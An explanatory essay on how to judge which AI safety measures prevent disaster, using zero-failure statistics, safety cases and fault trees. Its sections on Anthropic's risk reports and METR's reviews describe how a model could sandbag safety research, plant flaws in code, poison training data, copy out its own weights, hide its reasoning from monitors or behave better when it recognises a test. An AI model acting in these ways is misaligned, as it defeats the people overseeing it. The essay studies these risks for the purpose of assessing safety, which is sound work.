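# How to tell which AI safety measures prevent disaster when full-scale failure cannot be tested

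## What it means for a safety measure to carry weight, and why the direct test is unavailable

Companies that build advanced AI systems train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones), watch accounts for signs of misuse, and guard the files that hold a model's parameters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also call on developers to assess catastrophic risks but largely leave the method open. All of this costs money and staff time, and some of it gets in the way of legitimate users. Some of these safety measures presumably prevent disasters, but others may do nothing, and a developer who cannot tell which are which may cut one that prevents a disaster.

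Most of these measures work in layers, so that one layer can fail without causing disaster. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally gets through only where the holes line up. If one layer misses one attack in ten, and a second independently misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this multiplication and remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Company documents have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for proof that its safeguards suffice, because the company asserted that the other layers would hold if one failed but gave no specific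 reason to think they would be enough.

### Load-bearing and inert measures

A measure is load-bearing if removing it would materially raise the chance of disaster, given the other measures in place. It is inert if removing it would leave that chance unchanged. Because both definitions depend on what would happen without the measure, how often it is used is a poor guide to which one applies. A classifier that blocks thousands of requests a day is inert if the model would have refused all the dangerous ones anyway. A shutdown procedure that nobody has ever used may still be load-bearing.

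An imaginary AI service faces an average of one demand a year. A demand is an occasion when a safety measure is needed, in this case a serious attempt to use the system for mass harm. The service has four measures that fail independently of each other, and disaster follows only if all four fail to stop the same attempt.

| Measure | Attacks it misses | Yearly risk of disaster if it alone goes |
|---|---|---|
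| Refusal training | 1 in 5 | about 5% |
| Classifier | 1 in 10 | about 10% |
| Account monitoring | 1 in 2 | about 2% |
| Annual compliance declaration | all | about 1% |

With everything in place, the risk is 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2, or about 1% a year. The classifier carries the most weight, since losing it multiplies the risk by ten. Losing the monitoring doubles the risk, and losing the declaration does not change it. How large a rise counts as "material" is a policy choice, and for a big enough disaster even a rise from 1% to 1.1% might count. Real developers do not have this table and would find it hard to fill in.

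### Why a measure may appear to do nothing

Suppose the account monitoring has run for five years and has never stopped an attack that the other measures missed. It may never have been needed. The refusal training and the classifier together miss one attack in fifty, so at one attack a year the monitoring is needed about once in fifty years. We should therefore expect it to stop no such attack in five years, even though it halves the risk.

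A measure can be inert, meaning that removing it doesn't change the risk, because another measure backs it up. Suppose a company has two classifiers that catch exactly the same attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both multiplies the risk by ten. If the company tests them separately, finds that it can spare each, and drops both, it loses its most important protection. The effect of each remaining measure therefore has to be reassessed after every removal.

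The measure may also not work. For example, the monitoring may look for a pattern that no competent attacker shows, or send its alerts to an inbox that nobody reads. Finally, the danger may not exist. A rule against misusing a skill the model lacks is not needed, however well designed it is, though the next model may have that skill.

Only these last two explanations, that the measure fails or that the danger does not exist, justify calling a measure useless in itself. A measure that has not yet been needed is like insurance, and a measure with a backup becomes essential if the backup fails. The log is empty in all four cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

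### Why nobody can run the full-scale trial

The direct test would be to remove the measure from some working systems, keep it in others, and count disasters. Medicine tests drugs in a similar way, and a committee stops the trial if too many patients in one group die. In an AI trial, the first bad outcome would be the disaster the measure exists to prevent, and no one could undo it.

There are also too few cases to learn from. Jackson and colleagues observe that insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the near misses that might be studied instead are poorly documented. Only a handful of companies run the most capable systems, too few to divide into groups and compare.

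The answer also wouldn't stay true for long. Attackers adapt by exploiting the gap that a missing measure leaves and finding ways around a measure that works, so a measure's effect in its first year may be a poor guide to its effect in the third. Models change too, often several times a year, and by the time a record is long enough to be informative, the company has retired the system it describes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list of safety engineers, concedes that the usual statistical assumption of an unchanging system in unchanging use is normally wrong. He still defends the calculation, because a claim that fails under those ideal conditions is overoptimistic under real ones.

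### What a quiet record proves

If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the largest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

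Ten years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 disasters a year. (For a sample this small, the exact limit on the yearly chance is 26%.) Showing that the risk is below 1% a year takes 300 years without a disaster. If the imaginary service dropped its classifier and its risk rose to 10% a year, it would still have a better than one-in-three chance of going ten years without a disaster. Its managers could then cite those years as proof that the classifier had been a waste of money.

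A comparison between two groups needs far more data. Suppose the question is whether the account monitoring halves a yearly risk of 2%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that does. The number of system-years (one system running for one year) in each group is then

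*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

Two hundred companies, a hundred in each group, would have to run the trial for 23 years. They should expect about 46 disasters without the monitoring and 23 with it. Testing a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, would require about 73,000 system-years in each group.

Driverless cars show how hard this is even where trials are cheap and failures comparatively small. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers do. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. The software engineer Derek Jones objected on the same mailing list that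 a hundred cars is an arbitrary number, and that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini answered that this changes the question, because statistics from a large fleet show whether a vehicle already on the roads has been safe, whereas the regulator has to decide beforehand whether to allow it on the roads.

### The limit as engineers stated it in 1993

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Both are about how anyone could show, before use, that life-critical software such as flight controls almost never fails.

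Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it fails on average once in ten billion hours. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is over 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. Testing remains impractical even if bugs are fixed as they are found. Using failure data from six programs, Butler and Finelli projected how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed for each program to meet its target. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

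Butler and Finelli show that redundancy does not remove the testing problem. Separate teams can write three versions of the software and let them vote, but multiplying the small failure rates together is valid only if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million. Engineers could test for a century and most likely never see a joint failure. They would conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. Testing cannot confirm independence in systems that hardly ever fail, though it can expose a false assumption of independence in systems that fail fairly often.

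Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for a time *t* without failure, the odds that it will run for another *t* without failure are even. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure, unless they had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

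So the two authors looked for such grounds, and found each weaker than people suppose. Under the same assumption of initial ignorance, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still leaves one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. Inferring a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts requires the right model of how the parts interact. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. They concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating such extreme reliability in complex software. On this view, engineers might well achieve it but could not know that they had.

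Aviation's target is roughly ten thousand times stricter than the imaginary AI service's risk of 1% a year. That risk works out at about one disaster in a million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. The AI developer is hardly better off, though. An aircraft maker can test identical copies with realistic inputs, but the 300 disaster-free years that a 1% claim requires have to be years in which real attackers try their best. Looking back in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) held that their basic message had survived two decades of faster computers. They also rejected a common reading that their work sets a fixed numerical limit on claims. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can gather about it.

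### Testing the parts

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, but a system that acts once a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per case, could meet the same standard in 16 days. They thought the exception was of little use for flight software, but many AI safeguards are close to it. Serious attacks are rare, and a developer can run a classifier on thousands of simulated ones in an afternoon. If the classifier misses 300 out of 3,000, its miss rate is 10%, give or take one percentage point. If it misses none, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below one in a thousand.

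Those figures hold for attacks like the ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that when simulation makes it easy to run many trials, the doubt shifts from the number of trials to the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of whatever decides which answers were right. The same caution applies to tests of a whole AI system before release. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a procedure for determining when the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session has dropped below a chosen level. The guarantee covers sessions drawn from the expected pattern of use, or from one that differs from it in known ways, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the one input that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that testing before release cannot anticipate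 every way in which a model will fail.

A company can check much of a defence piece by piece in this way. It can measure how many alerts its staff read and how fast they act on them, and it can rehearse a shutdown. Fault trees, which trace a disaster back to combinations of smaller failures, turn such measurements into an estimate for the whole defence, and near misses show how the parts behaved when they were really needed. Jackson and colleagues suggest also validating risk models component by component when the whole model cannot be validated. Tests of single parts do not measure the chance that several fail on the same attack, and the 1% in the example depends on that chance. If every attack that beats the classifier also beats the refusal training and the monitoring, the yearly risk is about 10%.

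## Listing the measures and the claims that rest on them

A developer needs a list of its safety measures before it can test them one by one. For each measure, the list should give the threat, how the measure is meant to stop it, the evidence that the measure works, and the test result that would show it does not. If staff write down that result before they run any tests, they will find it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

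The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published a catalogue that could serve as a first draft of the list. It covers limits on what a model knows, training that shapes how it behaves, detection of dangerous use, control over who gets access, and support for outside defenders. It also records known weaknesses. For instance, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals. The catalogue excludes organisational security, so a company that copied it would leave out the protection of its own servers.

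Here are two rows for the imaginary AI service. One covers the classifier from the earlier example. The other covers a limit on outbound data, which guards against a different attack, theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Measure | Threat | Mechanism | Evidence that it works | What would show that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A user seeks help with mass harm | Screens requests and answers, and blocks dangerous ones | It missed 300 of 3,000 simulated attacks | A wording that reliably gets through; traffic that it never sees; proof that it blocks only what the model would refuse anyway |
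| Limit on outbound data | A thief copies the weights | Slows the copying so that staff have time to notice | A rehearsal with a dummy file of the same size | The dummy file leaves by another route, or leaves before anyone reacts |

The classifier's miss rate of 10% holds only for traffic that the classifier sees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its Claude models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the logs did not show the problem. Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent in that period. The search left 62 flagged conversations after Anthropic excluded those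 by its own teams and by people deliberately testing the defences. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

Accurate test results would not have revealed that gap. Suppose one attack in ten on the imaginary service comes through an unscreened channel. The classifier misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 19% of all attacks. The yearly risk of disaster is then 1.9%, instead of the 1% the developer believes it to be. If the same switch also disables the account monitoring on that channel, the risk is 2.9%. The row should therefore include which traffic the classifier covers and how anyone would find out that it had stopped running.

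The limit on outbound data can slow the theft of a model's weights but can't stop it alone. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Without the limit, a thief could copy them out over a ten-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. The service sends its users 40 gigabytes of answers a day, so the limit has to be higher than that. If it is 50 gigabytes a day, the thief can use the remaining 10 and needs 100 days, or 50 if the file compresses to half its size. The limit can prevent the theft only if somebody investigates odd traffic within that time and the thief can't walk out with a backup drive.

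Writing down the threat also shows how one measure depends on another. For example, someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier or account monitoring and can train it to stop refusing, so these protections all depend on keeping the weights secure.

The row for the annual compliance declaration is harder to fill in. The threat might be that staff forget a rule, and the mechanism that signing reminds them, but it is hard to say what evidence would support or undermine that claim. In the imaginary service, the declaration is assumed to have no effect. A real one might help if the person signing it had to check that the classifier was running on every channel. An incomplete row is therefore a reason to investigate a measure before deciding whether to drop it.

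### Why the list grows

Measures like the declaration are common enough in other industries to have a name, "safety clutter". The term refers to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people keep up for the sake of safety but that do not make the work safer. In the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, the safety researcher Drew Rae discusses the 2018 paper in which he and three colleagues coined the term. The paper describes the problem and offers a theory of it, but does not report a trial in which some workplaces dropped procedures and others kept them.

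Rae and his colleagues identified three mechanisms that produce clutter:

- **Duplication:** two activities do the same job, as when two teams at an AI company each require their own form describing the same model.
- **Generalisation:** a rule that suits one kind of work spreads to others. A company might require a biosecurity review for every model and then apply it to a model that only transcribes speech.
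- **Over-specification:** a rule prescribes more detail than safety requires, such as the exact wording of a warning that would work just as well in other words.

A layered defence may need two measures that perform the same function. Two classifiers, for example, may miss different attacks, or one may keep working when a wrong setting switches the other off. Rae says that where two activities perform the same function, "at least one out of the two is going to be unnecessary". That rule is sensible for forms, but it doesn't always hold for safety measures. Before removing a duplicate, a developer needs to know whether the two can fail separately.

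The researchers see the same imbalance behind all three mechanisms. Safety activities are easy to add but hard to remove, and opportunities to add them come up more often. Accidents, audits and new regulations prompt people to add rules, while few events prompt anyone to remove one. The burden of proof also tends to fall on removal. A manager can often add a check because it sounds sensible, but may have to show that nothing will go wrong before removing it, and an accident-free record will seldom be long enough to show that.

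Research in construction found a similar pattern, according to *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) from AIHS, Australia's professional body for workplace safety. Companies responded to serious accidents with blanket requirements that applied far beyond the work where the accident had happened. Other unnecessary rules had once made sense and stayed in place out of habit. One safety coordinator described a policy that was "still there" although it no longer matched what people did.

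Clutter wastes time, and Rae and his colleagues warn that it also makes people cynical and leads to surface compliance, where staff complete the paperwork without achieving its purpose. At an AI company, this could ruin a measure that works. For example, an analyst who has to sign off fifty pointless alerts a day may spend the same few seconds signing off a fifty-first that is a real attack.

### What staff can and cannot know

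The obvious way to find clutter is to ask the people who carry out the safety practices. Halligan (2023), in *In the name of safety*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, asked healthcare staff which safety practices they thought were of low value. Health professionals then rated the most frequently named practices to choose candidates for removal. Halligan then used interviews to study two practices, regular bedside rounds and the double-checking of medicines, and worked with staff to design a way to stop one form of double-checking.

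These steps identify practices that staff regard as useless, but the staff may be wrong. Suppose a second check catches one serious error per 20,000 doses, and a nurse double-checks 4,000 doses a year. The nurse will see it catch such an error about once in five years. Many nurses could work for several years without seeing one caught and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the check is a waste of time. Staff would be even more likely to misjudge the account monitoring in the imaginary service, because it is needed less often.

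Rae and his colleagues discuss clutter in terms of contribution (whether an activity makes the work safer), confidence (how sure people are that it does) and consensus (whether they agree). A survey can measure confidence and consensus but not contribution. People can be confident in something that does not work. The construction research that AIHS reported on found that companies used their total rate of recorded injuries as a guide to the risk of serious injury, though the evidence did not support doing so.

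Staff are much more reliable on whether a measure operates at all. They know whether anyone reads the alerts, whether the written procedure matches actual practice, and which permissions people share to save time. Their answers can fill in much of the mechanism column, but tests are needed to show what a rare attack would do.

### How a safety case is built

Companies also publish arguments that their systems are acceptably safe, and these can collect clutter just as lists of measures do. A report may cite twenty tests when its conclusion depends on two. The inventory's last column is useful here too. A reader can check whether the argument depends on each piece of evidence by asking whether the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently.

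The established form for such an argument is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

Engineers first describe the system and its surroundings. They then list the events that could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest. Some risk always remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. British regulators generally expect that person to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

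The engineers then set out the argument, often as a diagram. The claim they want to establish goes at the top, and below it go narrower claims which, if true, would make the top one true. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, and the engineers should state why that evidence supports the claim.

For the imaginary service, the top claim might be that the yearly risk of disaster from misuse is about 1%. Below it are claims about how often serious attacks come, how many of them each measure misses, and whether the measures fail independently. If attacks come twice a year instead of once, the answer rises to 2%. If the classifier missed 350 of the 3,000 test attacks instead of 300, it rises to just under 1.2%. The claim of independence matters most, since the risk could be as high as 10% without it, and it is the one claim that tests of single measures cannot support. (A fault tree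 does this kind of comparison systematically.)

### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review

In October 2025 Anthropic published a long argument of this kind about its model Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they call it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had reached some predetermined level of safety, whereas a risk report sets out whatever risk there is. Bowman did use the other term a month later, in the title of a talk about the report, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

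The report deals with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible, based on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

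Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, the model deliberately does poor work on safety research. In others, it plants flaws in code, corrupts the training data of later models, or manipulates decisions inside a government. In another, it copies its own weights out of the company. A limit on outbound data would slow this, as it would slow a human thief.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of the argument and further evidence that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. The final review lists nine minor issues, which are very unlikely to change that conclusion, and three significant issues, each of which makes some supporting claim less certain. It lists no critical issues, which would probably overturn the conclusion.

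One minor issue is that the report does not make clear which evidence matters most. Anthropic supported the claim about hiding with the model's similarity to earlier models, its general unreliability, and tests of its ability to carry out sabotage unnoticed. METR asked which of these counted for more, and suggested that the report identify the evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. Anthropic had partly done this. It named four things that kept the risk low (the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security) and warned that a serious weakening of any one could raise the risk substantially. But a reader could not tell which test results would amount to such a weakening.

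METR grades this as minor because it agreed with the conclusion anyway, but it matters more to someone deciding which measures to keep. One of METR's significant objections is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged certain kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data, to be too complex for the model. The difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current systems might be capable of such sabotage if there were none. If that is right, the safety claim depends on the precautions, and a manager who thought the model was simply incapable might drop them.

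METR also made its own list of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Early in the review, it sent them to Anthropic and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in tests, and that its written reasoning was not misleadingly innocent. The last assumption matters because Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

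Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The checklist exposed a mistaken assumption that readers of the finished argument could not have spotted.

Both sides still judged the risk to be low. METR thought the model could in theory have bad motives that never appeared in its written reasoning, and said this slightly reduced its confidence. It relied more on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities than on the model's apparent openness, so a much more capable model would need a different argument.

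METR's check on the company's answers was limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026 and has continued to publish risk reports. Its report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a section of load-bearing claims, which determine whether the assessment would also cover other models in the near future. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. Without this claim, the argument that Claude would not sabotage research at other companies is much weaker. METR also asked for claims about the model's abilities that a test could disprove, and withdrew this request after Anthropic revised the report.

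METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations to detect dangerous goals. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

How much a pass on safety tests should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to pass them. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and suppose a harmless model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would recognise the tests and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

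METR's harshest review concerns the risk that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous developments. Anthropic rated this risk from Opus 4.6 as very low in its February 2026 risk report. Most of its tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

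METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available in Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring. Five of them did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never given a direct answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that following up only the worrying answers can skew the results in one direction.

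This survey gives little reason to think that different evidence would have changed its conclusion. Nearly a third of the first answers conflicted with the conclusion, and it stayed the same. There may have been a good reason, since Anthropic said that the five respondents had been judging another threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But the company had not said beforehand how many worrying answers would count against its claim.

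METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. The lack of such reports is stronger evidence here than it usually is, because many people were trying to get as much work out of the model as they could, and anyone who had automated such a field would have had good reason to announce it.

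Anthropic's August 2026 report says more plainly what it rests on. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, it divides misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) into three kinds: known problems, unknown problems that affect the model's behaviour broadly, and unknown problems that appear only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is

probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

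Most of the case for low values depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight undetected. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

An assumption that supports several factors in a risk estimate matters more than its effect on any one of them would suggest. Suppose that, assuming a model cannot hide its problems, the chance of a broad undetected problem is 1%, and 30% of its harm would go unprevented. If the model can hide its problems, the lack of warning signs is weak evidence that there are none, and a fair estimate of the chance might be 10%. Staff would also respond more slowly, so perhaps 90% of the harm would go unprevented. The chance is then ten times larger and the unprevented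 share of harm three times larger, so the risk is thirty times larger.

thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts some of the evidence for it. Anthropic relies on noticing bad behaviour, yet its models had unintended access to the internet in more than 140,000 test runs before a later review brought this to light. He also objects to the way Anthropic uses its list of pathways, which now has eight entries. Ruling out eight dangers that a company has thought about and prepared for says little about a ninth that it has not.

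All of these reviews start from the company's own argument. METR has also begun to build its own assessments, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These assessments give the assessor more say over which questions come first and reduce a company's influence over its reviewer. An example of that influence is Anthropic's power to veto publication during the pilot reviews of 2026, which it did not use.

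### What safety engineers object to

Engineers who work on safety cases in other industries think that AI researchers use the term without much of the method. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming, and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base their confidence mainly on decisions made throughout the aircraft's design, and they keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft leaves service.

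They also criticize how AI researchers construct the arguments. One published example puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. They question the usual focus on catastrophes, too. If a model's pursuit of the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, the analysis will miss smaller failures with the same cause.

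AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise the result may be what engineers call paper safety, a document that confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a related complaint, that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

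The criticism applies to some AI work more than to the rest. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several AI authors briefly mention earlier and later stages, and that the mathematical methods used for simpler software may not work for large AI models. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic's pilot, besides approving a finished product, led the company to change how it trains models to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

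Even a complete diagram covering every stage would not show a manager which branches matter. Feakins and colleagues' example for an imagined AI system places evidence from development, release and later use under each hazard, but does not show how much weaker the top claim would be if one of those pieces failed. A developer still has to assess that separately. Their insistence on covering the whole life of a system is still useful in practice. Anthropic's classifiers could have passed every test before release in May 2025, and a safety case that ended there would have missed the eleven months in which they were not running on the contractors' traffic.

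## Calculating each measure's share with a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to calculate how much each measure lowers the risk. They put the disaster, called the top event, at the top of a diagram and ask what would have to go wrong for it to happen. They then ask the same question about each of those failures, and stop when they reach failures whose likelihood they can measure or estimate.

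The failures join at gates. At an AND gate, everything underneath has to fail. At an OR gate, one failure is enough. If two failures are independent and have chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance of trouble passing through the gate is:

- AND gate: *p*₁ × *p*₂
- OR gate: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which is close to *p*₁ + *p*₂ when both are small

Analysts follow the gates down from the disaster at the top of the tree to find the cut sets, the combinations of failures that are enough to cause it. They keep only the minimal cut sets, which would not cause the disaster without every one of their failures. When disasters are rare, the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each minimal cut set.

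According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It combined them with event trees, which run in the opposite direction, from a first fault such as a loss of coolant to the ways the accident could develop. The study used both to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it down into smaller events and giving each a probability.

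### A tree for the imaginary service

In the earlier example, the imaginary AI service faced one attack a year and had a single route to disaster. Suppose the service has grown and thieves are now interested in it too. The new figures are also invented.

In the misuse path, ten people or groups a year seriously try to get the model's help with mass harm. Disaster follows only if vetting (checks on who may open an account), refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring all fail. In the theft path, somebody tries to steal the model's weights about once every five years. The thief succeeds only if access control (rules about which staff and machines can reach the weights) and the limit on outbound data both fail. The example counts every successful theft as a disaster because the thief can then run the model without safeguards.

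| Path | Attempts a year | Chance that each measure fails | Disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10 | Vetting 0.5, refusal training 0.3, classifier 0.02, monitoring 0.4 | 0.012 |
| Theft | 0.2 | Outbound data limit 0.1, access control 0.05 | 0.001 |

Each row is an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two rows. The misuse path gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.012 disasters a year, and the theft path gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. The total is 0.013, or about one disaster in 77 years. As before, this assumes that the measures fail independently.

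An "attempt" here has to mean a whole campaign. If the classifier missed 2% of single messages, and each new wording gave the attacker a fresh chance, the attacker would more likely than not get through within 35 tries. An analyst who used the single-message miss rate in the tree would make the classifier look much stronger than it is.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead accounts for persistence by having the developer measure how much time users would need to find a hole in the safeguards, and compare it with an estimate of how much time people who want to cause harm would be willing to devote. The result is the added risk from releasing the AI system with its safeguards, compared with not releasing it. This method suits determined attackers better than a fixed chance of failure does, although the estimate of how long they would keep trying may be hard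 to check.

### Two scores for each measure

US nuclear plants have long had to treat some equipment as safety-related, and risk calculations later revealed that part of it mattered little, while some equipment outside the rules mattered a lot. Analysts there use two scores to tell which is which. The first is Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the total risk that runs through cut sets containing a given failure:

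Fussell-Vesely importance = risk through cut sets that contain the failure ÷ total risk

The second is risk achievement worth, or RAW, which is the factor by which the risk would grow if the measure were gone:

RAW = total risk if the measure has certainly failed ÷ total risk now

The classifier's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.012 ÷ 0.013, or 0.92. If the classifier failed every time, the misuse path would produce 0.6 disasters a year instead of 0.012, so its RAW is 0.601 ÷ 0.013, or 46.

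| Measure | Fussell-Vesely importance | Disasters a year without it | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.92 | 0.601 | 46 |
| Refusal training | 0.92 | 0.041 | 3.2 |
| Access control | 0.08 | 0.032 | 2.5 |
| Account monitoring | 0.92 | 0.031 | 2.4 |
| Vetting | 0.92 | 0.025 | 1.9 |
| Outbound data limit | 0.08 | 0.022 | 1.7 |

Fussell-Vesely importance cannot rank the four misuse measures, because they are all in the same cut set and so get the same score. If any one of them worked perfectly, it would block the whole misuse path. Halving the failure chance of any one of the four would cut the yearly risk from 0.013 to 0.007, so the developer should start with whichever is cheapest to improve.

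RAW distinguishes vetting from the classifier because it is higher for measures that seldom fail. Vetting already lets half of the attackers through, so losing it only doubles the misuse risk. Losing the classifier multiplies the risk by fifty, because it stops 98% of the attempts that reach it.

The annual compliance declaration shows why the two scores are not interchangeable. Suppose an analyst adds it to the misuse path with a failure chance of 1 because it stops nobody. Its RAW is exactly 1, which correctly indicates that removing it would not change the risk. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.92, the same as the classifier's, because a declaration that stopped every attacker would remove 92% of the risk. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore indicates which measures would be worth improving, while a developer deciding which measures it can remove needs RAW.

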